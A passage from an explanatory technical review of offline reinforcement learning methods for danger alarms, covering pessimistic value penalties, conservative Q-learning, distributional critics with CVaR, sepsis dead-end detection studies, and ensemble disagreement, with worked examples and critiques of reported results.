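| Shortcut | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Cracked bridge | 399 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unopened door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 (raised from −1) |

The penalty makes the robot take the main path instead of the shortcut, which it would otherwise choose based on eight tries. The bridge and the door get the same value, although the recordings contain 379 falls from the bridge and nothing about the door.

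The size of the penalty affects how many safe states look bad. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a penalty proportional to H/√N, where H is the number of steps and N is the number of visits, as overly pessimistic because it allows for the widest possible spread of returns. A penalty based on the estimated variance adapts better to the data. Ignoring constants, the H/√N penalty is 1 for a ten-step task with 100 visits. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance-based penalty is 0.05. The variance-based penalty handles rare disasters poorly, because the estimated variance leaves out any disaster that is not in the data. Bounds of this type usually add a second term that depends only on the number of visits.

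### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues call a penalty valid if, with a chosen probability such as 95%, it is at least as large as the error in the estimate for every state, action and step at once. They prove that the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

V\*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path)

The left side is how much the agent loses, from its starting state, by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one.

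The fork shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose that the penalties in the table are valid and the main path really is the best option. Its estimate could be 0.10 too low, and the penalty takes off another 0.10, so its pessimistic value is at most 0.20 below its true value. Any option the robot prefers must have a pessimistic value at least as high, and a true value at least as high as that. The robot therefore loses at most 0.20. (The proof actually uses a larger β, which grows with the length of the task and the number of state-action pairs.)

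The data need to cover only the path the optimal policy would take. Gaps elsewhere do no harm, because the penalty keeps the agent from preferring an action just because it has rarely appeared in the data. If the data cover the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. But if the unopened door is the best option, the bound on the loss is 2, which is uninformative because the robot can lose at most 1. Jin and colleagues also show that some such loss is unavoidable. For tasks with a certain linear structure, no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the size and length of the task.

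The proof shows that a valid penalty puts every estimate at or below the learned policy's true value, so an alarm that sounds when V̂ is below 0.5 would catch every state where that policy's true value is below 0.5. But nothing limits how far an estimate can fall below the true value, so the proof allows any number of false alarms. The proof also assumes that the recordings come from the environment where the agent will work, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that learns from data recorded on a dry floor and then works on a wet one.

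### Conservative Q-learning

Counting visits does not work when a robot never sees exactly the same camera image twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead build pessimism into the training of the network. Their method, CQL, minimizes this loss over the recorded states:

α · ( E_{a∼μ}[Q(s,a)] − E_{a∼data}[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ]

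The average over μ lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours, which the critic often overrates. The average over the data has a minus sign, so it raises the values of recorded actions. The squared term is the ordinary training error with a bootstrapped target, and α sets how strong the pessimism is. In the most common version, a smooth maximum over all actions, log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), replaces the average over μ.

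If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, each update has an exact solution:

new Q(s,a) = target − α · ( μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Here π_β(a|s) is how often the action appears in the data for that state. Suppose the recorded robot walked 90% of the time and ran 10% of the time, while the new policy does each half the time. With α = 0.1, the value of running falls by 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.40 and the value of walking rises by 0.04, so the policy's average value falls by 0.18.

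The lower bound of standard CQL therefore holds for the average under the policy, and the value of an individual action can be too high if that action is common in the data. Dropping the term that raises recorded actions gives a lower bound for every action, provided α is large enough to outweigh sampling errors. It also makes the estimates more pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns for the simulated robot Hopper:

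| Source of the recordings | Standard CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-skill and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium-skill policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated the values, while even the lowest estimate from 20 critics was far too high. But these figures are averages over the recorded states, so they do not show whether the values were low just before a fall.

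The lower bound applies to V(s) but not to the Q-value of the chosen action. An alarm based on that Q-value is most likely to miss a dangerous action that the recorded agents took routinely. The action gap also becomes misleading. If walking and running are both worth 1, one update in the example moves their estimates to 1.04 and 0.60. The gap of 0.44 makes the choice look important, but it reflects only how often each action appears in the recordings. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL widens gaps of this kind, which helps the agent avoid unfamiliar actions.

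CQL also becomes less cautious as the policy gets closer to the one that produced the recordings. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, leaving approximation error aside, the underestimate shrinks to zero as the two policies become the same. CQL would therefore not lower the value estimates of an alarm that monitors the operators who made the recordings, even in a state that appears only once in the data.

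All these bounds apply only to states in the dataset, which is their most serious limitation for an alarm. CQL training lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but the network still extrapolates in states unlike any in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may encounter such states in use.

### One low value, two kinds of warning

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids places where the data are uninformative, even if their true value might be high. When choosing actions, the robot at the fork can treat the cracked bridge and the unopened door alike, since it has a better option than either. A person who gets an alarm needs to know which one triggered it, because the right response to the bridge is to turn back, while a look through the window may be enough for the door. In a hospital, a low value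 from CQL could mean either that a patient is dying or that doctors rarely give the treatment.

One can reply that caution is right in both cases. If the robot can't undo a mistake and a person would stop it anyway, the reason for the alarm hardly matters. Unfamiliar states may also be more dangerous than average, because skilled operators avoid danger and so it is missing from the recordings. And an alarm based on V does not go off just because some options are unfamiliar, since V uses the best action. At the fork, V is 0.70 because of the main path. V falls to zero only where every option is either bad or unknown.

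Lowering value estimates where data are thin causes more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 states are dangerous, and that 5,000 states are unfamiliar and contain half of the dangers. An ordinary alarm might catch 45 of the 50 familiar dangers, raise 95 false alarms and miss every danger in the unfamiliar states. A pessimistic alarm that also sounds in every unfamiliar state catches 50 more dangers but adds 4,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct drops from 32% to under 2%. This is worthwhile only if missing a danger is worse than raising 99 false alarms, which could easily be true for a surgical robot but is unlikely for a warehouse robot that has to stop at every alarm.

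Lowering value estimates where data are thin can also keep the data thin, because the agent avoids those states. A robot that always turns back at a door never learns what is behind it, so it will keep flagging that area as dangerous unless somebody collects the missing data.

If a method computes the penalty separately from the value estimate, a designer can report both numbers. The bridge then has an estimate of 0.05 with a penalty of 0.05, and the door has an estimate of 0 with a penalty of 1. Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as the second number. CQL doesn't provide a second number because it builds its pessimism into the network's Q-values.

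### How often a cautious hazard critic missed danger

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) directly measured the errors of a cautious hazard critic. Their method, FOCAL, trains the critic to estimate the score of the worst moment still to come, where a safe moment scores −1 and a violation scores 25. An estimate above 0 after an action is a warning that the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

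These numbers make the critic sensitive to small risks of a violation. If an action leads to an immediate violation with probability p and is otherwise safe, its score should be about −1 + 26p, which is above 0 once p exceeds 4%. To avoid underrating hazards, FOCAL also uses the higher of two critics' estimates and considers only recorded actions when looking for the safest one.

The researchers then ran the finished policies and checked how the critic had rated each action taken. They counted a step as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode.

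| Task | Steps | Missed dangers | False alarms | "Safe" ratings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | No violations | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | No violations | 20.3% | 100% |
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |

The critic missed between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps on the three tasks that had any. FOCAL's average cost on those tasks was still within the benchmark's limit in the main experiments, so passing such a benchmark does not show that the critic reliably flags unsafe steps.

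The last column looks reassuring mainly because most steps were safe. The figures for DroneRun imply that about 14% of steps were unsafe and only about 26% of alarms were correct. If one step in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 440 would be correct.

The test may still understate how well the critic detects danger. A safe action counts as unsafe if the policy makes a mistake much later in the episode. The critic also helped choose the actions it was tested on. FOCAL generates 16 candidates, discards those with a hazard score above 0 and takes the most rewarding of the rest, so a dangerous action gets through when the critic underestimates its hazard. The same critic might miss fewer dangers if it only monitored another agent.

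Keswani and colleagues warn that thin data near the edge of safety can make the agent either too cautious or unsafe. They retrained FOCAL on the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, and the new policies had no violations on any of the three tasks tested. The reward score fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, but hardly changed on HalfCheetah. The lower rewards could result from caution, but these tasks reward speed and penalize too much of it, so the low-cost runs may simply have been slow. The researchers suggest adding an uncertainty estimate to the hazard critic to penalize actions that the data barely cover.

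### Do learned safety values track hazards?

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) examined what safety values a network learns when its training includes no pessimism. The network scores each state and learned only from pairs of short clips, with the safer clip in each pair labeled. Training pushes the safer clip's total score above the other's. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so they contained no human error. The researchers call the score a value, though it is not an expected return, and use it to pick safe runs for a robot to imitate. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of 15 tasks.

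The score gave some advance warning. On all nine tasks examined, it was two to four standard deviations lower just before a violation than in the states furthest from one. Single-state scores were noisy, though, and a rolling average was much steadier. One reason is that training uses only the sum of the scores in each clip, so raising one state's score by 1 and lowering another's by 1 in the same clip makes no difference to training. The 1,000 training pairs also covered only 1.4% to 4.2% of the states in each dataset, so almost all scores were generalized from other states.

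This noise is a problem for an alarm with a fixed threshold, because a single low score can set it off. When Haroon and Fleming chose runs by their lowest score, the policies that imitated those runs met the cost limit on four of nine tasks, compared with eight when they used the average. A rolling average would make an alarm steadier, but its warnings would come somewhat later.

To see whether the scores reflected where the hazards were, they ran a simulated robot 100 times on each of three layouts of a navigation task. They calculated the rank correlation between the score in each state and the distance to the nearest hazard. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. Then they repeated the comparison in the same states with the robot's velocity set to zero.

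| Layout | Robot moving | Same states, velocity set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Haroon and Fleming write that the match largely collapses, which is more accurate for layout A than for the other two. They conclude that the score depends on both position and motion. This need not be a fault, since a robot heading fast towards a hazard is in more danger than one parked beside it. But the training data may contain few examples of a robot standing still mid-route, so extrapolation error could explain part of the drop.

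Clusters of hazards got lower scores than isolated hazards, which the recorded robots had rarely visited. Thin data therefore seem to have made some hazards look safer than they were. A penalty for thin data would correct that error, but it would also lower the score of every safe spot the robots had rarely visited.

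## Learning the full distribution of outcomes, with a test on intensive-care patients

A value estimate is an average, so even a perfect one can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one action always returns −0.2, and another returns 0 with probability 98% and −10 with probability 2%. Both average −0.2, so an exact critic gives them the same Q-value. A penalty for actions with little data would not separate them if the agent has tried both equally often. *Distributional reinforcement learning* trains the critic to predict how likely each return is, so an alarm can respond to the 2% chance of −10.

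### A Bellman equation for distributions

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, treat the return as a random variable Z(s,a), whose mean is the Q-value. It obeys an equation much like the ordinary one:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′,A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution, and the capitals mark quantities that depend on chance. To update its prediction, the critic mixes the return distributions for the possible next states in proportion to their probabilities, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. Suppose a step earns 1 point and leads to a state where the return is 2 with probability 90% and −10 with probability 10%. With γ = 0.9, the return from the step is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 with probability 90% and 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 with probability 10%. An ordinary critic would estimate only the mean, 1.72.

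For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeating this update brings any starting guess steadily closer to the true distribution. If the agent keeps switching to the action with the highest mean, only the means are sure to converge this way. In their example, one action returns 0 and another returns either 1 or −1, plus a small bonus that makes it the better choice. If the bonus is 0.01 and the critic underestimates the risky action's value by 0.02, the agent switches to the safe action. The prediction for the preceding state then changes from an even chance of losing 0.99 to a certain 0. The mean has moved by only 0.01, but the prediction no longer includes a large loss. An alarm based on distributions should therefore be more reliable for a finished policy than for one that is still changing.

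### Quantiles and the worst outcomes

A distribution can take infinitely many shapes, so, as *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, practical methods rely on approximations. One common choice is a set of quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that 5% of outcomes fall below. *Quantile regression* learns it as follows:

1. Draw a possible return for the next state from the critic's own prediction, multiply it by γ and add the reward. This is the target.
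2. If the target is above the current estimate, raise the estimate by 0.05 of a step.
3. If the target is below it, lower the estimate by 0.95 of a step.

The movements balance when 5% of targets lie below the estimate, because 95% × 0.05 = 5% × 0.95. Other quantiles use other weights.

The number of quantiles limits what the critic can represent. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, at 2.5%, 7.5% and so on, every estimate for the risky action at the start of this section would be 0, because the bad outcome occupies only the lowest 2% of the distribution. With 50 quantiles, the lowest is at 1%, and its estimate would be −10. An *implicit quantile network* takes the quantile level as an input, so it can estimate any quantile rather than a fixed set.

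An alarm then needs to turn the distribution into one number. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. For the risky action, the worst 5% consists of the 2% that return −10 and another 3% that return 0:

5% CVaR = (2 × (−10) + 3 × 0) / 5 = −4

The safe action has a CVaR of −0.2 whatever fraction is chosen, so an alarm with a threshold of −1 would flag only the risky one. The 5% quantile would make the risky action look safer, because it is 0 for that action and −0.2 for the safe one. The chosen fraction also matters, since the risky action's CVaR is −10 at 1%, −1 at 20% and −0.2 at 100%, where it equals the mean.

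CVaR depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest data. An agent that has tried the risky action 50 times has a 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% chance of never having seen the bad outcome. If it estimates CVaR directly from those 50 tries, the possible results are:

| Bad outcomes in 50 tries | Probability | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −4 |
| 2 | 19% | −8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −10 |

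The estimate is right about as often as it makes the risky action look harmless. A network can do better by generalizing from similar states, but only if the data from those states include the bad outcome and the states really are similar.

### Spread that comes from chance

Bellemare and colleagues stress that their distribution describes randomness in what happens to the agent (aleatoric uncertainty), not uncertainty about the environment (epistemic uncertainty). A distributional critic still returns a distribution in a state unlike any in its training data, and that distribution may be narrow and reassuring. Extrapolation error can affect every quantile at once.

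*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a different distribution for epistemic uncertainty. It takes all the environments that fit the data, weights them by plausibility, and works out the expected return in each. Suppose a robot loses 1 point if it falls. On a floor where it is known to fall half the time, the expected return is −0.5 in every plausible environment, so this distribution has no spread. On a new floor where the robot is equally likely to always fall or never fall, the distribution is split evenly between −1 and 0. The robot's predicted returns are the same on both floors, an even chance of −1 or 0. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble of critics is a way to look for epistemic uncertainty with less compute.

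### Two critics for patients with sepsis

In the fullest test of such an alarm, Fatemi and colleagues looked for dead-ends in the hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps. Each step has 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network condensed each patient's history into a state. The researchers then trained two critics on these states, using double Q-learning without a discount. The death critic's reward was −1 when a patient died, and the recovery critic's was +1 when a patient recovered. All other rewards were zero.

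Under the death critic's rewards, every course of treatment ends with a return of −1 or 0. An average of these returns can equal −1 only if all of them do. If the best treatment gives the patient a 1% chance of survival, the exact value is −0.99. Fatemi and colleagues prove this by working forwards from a state whose value is exactly −1. Every state that can follow it must either be a death or also have a value of −1, and so on until the patient dies. The result requires undiscounted values, because discounting moves the value of a certain but distant death closer to 0.

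In theory, then, some threshold just above −1 separates dead-ends from all other states. Fatemi and colleagues first tested this in a small grid world where they knew which states were dead-ends. In this world, once the agent enters a certain zone, it drifts towards death whatever it does. A threshold of −0.7 identified most of the zone, with a few mistakes where the critic had not finished learning.

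For the patients, they had to set the thresholds much further from −1:

| Flag | Death critic's value | Recovery critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.25 or lower | 0.75 or lower |
| Yellow | −0.15 or lower | 0.85 or lower |

They also used the median value over the 25 treatments instead of the highest, because extrapolation error may have inflated the highest. A red flag therefore means roughly that the treatment with the median value carries an estimated 25% risk of death. That risk is serious but far from certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a strict dead-end. They chose the thresholds from plots of the test patients' values, so the error rates on those patients may be slightly too low.

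If every patient either dies or recovers, the minimum probability of death is 1 minus the maximum probability of recovery. With exact values, the two conditions for a flag would always agree, making the second critic redundant. In practice, the two critics' estimates have different errors, so requiring both conditions removes some false alarms. Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, the death critic alone put 5.4% of the patients who died and 0.4% of those who survived past the red threshold. Using both critics reduced these figures to 2.7% and 0.2%.

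### Training on extra deaths

Deaths were rare in the training data because each patient who died supplied only one fatal step. Fatemi and colleagues therefore built each batch from 62 ordinary steps and 2 final steps of patients who died. If the average record had 12 steps, only about 40% of ordinary batches would contain a death. The two extra steps would raise the average number of deaths per batch from 0.5 to 2.5.

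This helps the critics learn what precedes a death, but it distorts their scores, as balanced batches did for the fear model. Suppose that a fifth of patients in some late condition die at the next step. If training samples those deaths five times as often as they occur in the data, they make up (5 × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 56% of the critic's examples for that condition. So a value of −0.25 is better treated as a score than as a 25% probability of death.

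The overestimation that Fatemi and colleagues warn of has the opposite effect, making missed dangers more likely. They do not measure which effect was stronger.

### How many patients the flags caught

They tested the critics on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. The table shows the share of each group with a flag at a given time before the end of the record. Patients with a red flag at that time are not also counted as yellow.

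| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

False alarms were rare, and the flags became more common as death approached. But four hours before death, 78% of the patients who died still had no red flag, and 60% had neither flag. The early figures also come from few patients. The percentages for 48 hours before death all fit a group of 185 patients who died, so the 2.7% is probably five people.

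A long-lasting flag was a stronger sign that a patient would die. About a third of the patients who died were flagged red for eight hours or more without a break, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Of the patients who died, 89% had no flag in their first eight hours, so most did not look hopeless at the start.

The rates in the table are for single checks, but a working alarm checks each patient repeatedly. With a 1.5% false-alarm rate at each of 18 checks, an alarm would wrongly flag about 24% of survivors at least once if its errors were independent. Because a patient who looks ill at one check usually looks ill at the next, the errors are correlated and the share should be lower than 24%, though it must still be higher than 1.5%. When another team retrained this alarm on different records and used the yellow thresholds, it flagged 11% of survivors at least once.

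### Adding distributions and pessimism

That team was Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, and Killian and Ghassemi had also worked on the first study. Their paper, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), replaced both of the first study's critics with implicit quantile networks. It also added the penalty from CQL to training, which lowers the estimated values of treatments that the data do not support.

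The program scores each treatment by drawing 1,000 returns from the predicted distribution and averaging the lowest fraction α, which gives the CVaR. The alarm sounds when the median score across the 25 treatments is at or below −0.5 for the death critic and at or below 0.5 for the recovery critic. In the grid world, two deliberately bad policies led the agent into the fatal zone 10,000 times. The new alarm sounded an average of three steps earlier than the old one.

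The hospital data, this time in hourly steps, covered 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. The test set had about 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died. For each of 100 pairs of thresholds, Killian and colleagues counted how many patients in each group were flagged at least once. They plotted the share flagged among patients who died against the share flagged among survivors, which gives the *ROC curve*. The area under it is the probability that a random patient who died is rated as riskier than a random survivor. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

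| Critics | Without CQL | With CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only the mean | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Predict the distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Each change helped by more than 0.1 on its own, but adding distributions to a critic that already had CQL gained only 0.022. With 167 deaths, the standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so this gain could be due to chance. The paper describes the two distributional figures as averages over all values of α in one place, but as the best result in another. If they are the best of many, they are biased upwards in the same way as the highest of several noisy Q-values.

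Killian and colleagues describe the overall rise from 0.663 to 0.791 as a 20% improvement in detection. The 20% comes from the ratio of two areas, so it does not mean that the alarm caught 20% more patients. Some of the improvement may also come from tuning, because they ran 100 tuning trials for the new critics, while the old critics' network size and learning rate match those published for the earlier data.

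The best results came from mild pessimism, with a CQL weight of 0.035, and at weights above 0.2 the new alarm did worse than the old one. A strong penalty lowers the values of unusual treatments for every patient, which probably makes it harder to distinguish dying patients from the others.

### What the tail adds when the outcome is death or survival

CVaR is useful for the two actions at the start of this section because they have the same mean and different tails. That cannot happen when the only returns are −1 for death and 0 for survival. If p is the probability of death, the exact CVaR is

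CVaR_α = −min(1, p/α)

A patient with a 3% risk has a 10% CVaR of −0.3, and one with a 6% risk has −0.6. Their means, −0.03 and −0.06, rank them in the same order, so even an exact distribution adds no information the alarm could use beyond the mean. Lowering α has the same effect as setting a more sensitive threshold on the mean.

CVaR even loses some information. At α = 0.1, every patient with a 10% or higher risk of death gets a value of −1, so −1 no longer marks only dead-ends. The threshold of −0.5 would flag every patient with at least a 5% risk, in a group where 13.5% died.

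The new alarm beat the old one at every value of α, including 1, where CVaR is the mean, so its advantage does not depend on looking at the worst outcomes. The tails might still carry an extra signal, because learned distributions are not exact, but better training is a likelier source of the advantage. Bellemare and colleagues argue that learning a whole distribution makes a network's approximations more stable, and their agent earned higher scores on Atari games even though it chose actions by the mean.

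These objections to CVaR don't apply where outcomes vary in severity. For example, a robot might scratch a table or crush a hand, so its returns have many possible values, and two actions with the same mean return can have very different tails.

### How much earlier the warnings came

Killian and colleagues report that their alarm sounded 10 hours earlier than the original on average. The gain depended on α and reached about 20 hours at some settings. But the gain was very similar for patients who survived and those who died, so the alarm also sounded earlier for people who did not need it.

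The paper's appendix shows the drawback. The first three columns below follow from its figures for thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, and the last column follows from the sizes of the two groups in the test set.

| Alarm | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yellow thresholds | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| New, α = 1 (the mean) | 42% | 16% | 36% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 26% |
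| New, α = 0.25 | 14% | 51% | 21% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 9% | 70% | 17% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 5% | 80% | 16% |

At α = 0.05 the alarm misses very few deaths, but it is close to flagging everyone, since 16% of the patients it flags die, compared with 13.5% of all patients. At α = 1 it improves on the original, because it catches more deaths and its flags are correct about as often.

An alarm can warn earlier if it flags more people. A fair comparison of lead time would set both alarms to flag the same share of survivors and then measure how early each one sounds. Killian and colleagues compare the areas under the ROC curves, which account for false alarms, but they do not compare lead times this way. Part of the 10 hours probably comes from the more sensitive setting.

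A ward might accept five false alarms for each patient who goes on to die if a flag only prompts a nurse to check the patient again, but probably not if it prompts a change of drugs. Killian and colleagues let clinicians choose α, and present the range of settings as an advantage of the method.

### Why the records cannot show that death was unavoidable

A state is a dead-end only if no possible treatment would work, and a patient's record contains only the treatments that patient received. When a flagged patient dies, the death shows that the patient was at high risk, but not that every other treatment would have failed. Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients with long enough records before and after their first red or yellow flag, and 77 of them survived.

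Decisions to stop treatment add to the problem. The study counts the end of a patient's record as the time of death, which can be when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks for treatment to stop. Fatemi and colleagues print notes on three patients who died, and in all three cases the family or staff had discussed moving to comfort care. If doctors stop treating patients who look a certain way, those patients die, and the critic learns that their condition is fatal. If a hospital then used the critic's alarm to decide whom to stop treating, it would make the prediction come true. Both teams state that nobody should use their flags alone to deny care.

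The comparison of treatments is weaker still, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. Suppose two equally large groups look the same in the data, but one is much sicker for reasons that the doctors can see but that aren't in the record.

| Group | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 80% | 30% | 40% |
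| Other patients | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Both together | 45% | 27% | 11% |

The drug saves lives in both groups, but it appears to more than double the risk of death. This is *confounding*, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove it. Fatemi and colleagues found that about a day before death, 12% of the treatments given to patients who died passed the red threshold, and that other treatments had better values. They suggest that better options were available, but confounding could produce the same pattern. They leave the causal question to future work.

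Confounding does less harm to an alarm that only has to recognize danger, since a high dose of vasopressors is a sign that a patient is very ill. But such an alarm may be detecting danger that doctors have already recognized, because each patient's state includes the latest treatment. Fatemi and colleagues write in their introduction that the values captured patients' decline 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened, but their plots of average patients show the values falling at the same time as fluids and vasopressors rise steeply. Neither study compares the alarm with the doctors' own judgement at the same moment, which would be a useful test.

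### Tests since 2023

No independent test of either alarm seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The second study does not count as an independent test of the first, because both use records from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap (2001 to 2012 for the first, 2008 to 2019 for the second).

Both teams grouped irregular measurements and treatments into fixed time steps, and related research gives some reason for caution about this. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a simulated trial in which common ways of grouping the data produced treatment models that adapted poorly when the timing of decisions varied. Standard tests on past records could not detect the fault, because the test records had the same artificial time steps. Sun (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*,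 compared several step lengths and got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours, shorter than the four hours that Fatemi and colleagues used. Both papers study models that recommend treatments, so the effect on an alarm could be smaller.

It is also hard to check from patient records whether another treatment would have been better. The usual method gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model recommends, and there may be almost none. For a model that sets sedative doses, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024) reports that the records of 2,531 patients carried as much information as 3 patients would have if their doctors had followed the model. In a second group of 274 patients, the equivalent number was 8.

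Testing the alarm is easier, since researchers can compare its flags with who died. Suitable records exist beyond Boston: according to CHEST Physician, a study of when to start the drug vasopressin used data on 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 US hospitals. Running either alarm on data like these would show whether it still flags the patients at highest risk where doctors treat sepsis differently. To find out whether a warning helps patients, a hospital would have to give it to some doctors and not to others, and compare their patients' outcomes.

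## Using disagreement between value estimates as a warning

A single risk estimate of 50% could mean that a floor is slippery or only that it is new. Comparing estimates from several separately trained critics, called an *ensemble*, can distinguish the two cases. After thousands of crossings of a wet floor where the robot slips half the time, the critics' estimates should all be near 50%. Their estimates for a new floor are guesses, and might range from 5% to 95%. The spread of the estimates is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

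### Five critics in two states

A typical ensemble works as follows:

1. Create several networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights.
2. Optionally, give each network a different random part of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each critic a 50% chance of receiving each recorded step.
3. Train every network as a critic.
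4. While the agent runs, compute the standard deviation of the estimates and sound the alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Where data are plentiful, the training targets pull every critic towards the same value. Where there are none, each estimate depends on that critic's starting weights and on how it generalizes from other states. Suppose five reward critics rate a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar stairwell:

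| State | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.14 | 7.86 | 7.8 |
| Stairwell | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 8.0 | 4.24 | 3.76 | 2 |

An alarm that sounds when the mean of the value estimates is low would treat the two states alike, while one that sounds when their standard deviation exceeds 1 would sound only in the stairwell.

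The spread can also serve as a pessimism penalty, as in the fifth column. Taking the lowest estimate has much the same effect. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an analysis showing that the lowest estimate roughly equals the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. In this example the multiple is 1.41 in both states. With failure critics, a cautious designer would add the spread to the mean instead of subtracting it.

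If each critic predicts a distribution of returns, the ensemble can measure both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) treats the critics' disagreement about each quantile as epistemic uncertainty, and the variance of their averaged distribution as aleatoric uncertainty. In the wet floor example, only the aleatoric uncertainty would be large.

### How critics can be wrong together

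Now suppose that the stairwell is really worth −10, but all five critics rate it between 7.8 and 8.2. The alarm stays off, although the average estimate is too high by 18. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, split the critics' average squared error into two parts:

average of (Qᵢ − Q)² = σ² + (μ − Q)²

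Here Q is the true value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates. Disagreement measures only the first part, which is 0.02 in the stairwell; the second part is 324.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the same problem for panels of AI judges that score answers. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement among J judges is

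σ² · (J − 1)/J · (1 − ρ)

For five judges with σ² = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 if their errors are independent and 0.08 if the correlation is 0.9, though each judge is equally inaccurate in both cases. The paper concludes that scores and disagreement alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires an outside check or further assumptions. The algebra does not depend on what the estimates describe, so it should hold for critics too.

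Critics can share errors because they usually have the same data, design and training method. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never received a reward, every critic may learn to predict zero everywhere. Failure critics trained only on safe runs have the same problem because all their targets are zero. They may all predict that a ledge absent from those runs is safe. The critics in a large ensemble can also all overestimate value, as Kumar and colleagues' 20 critics did on Hopper.

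### Shared targets

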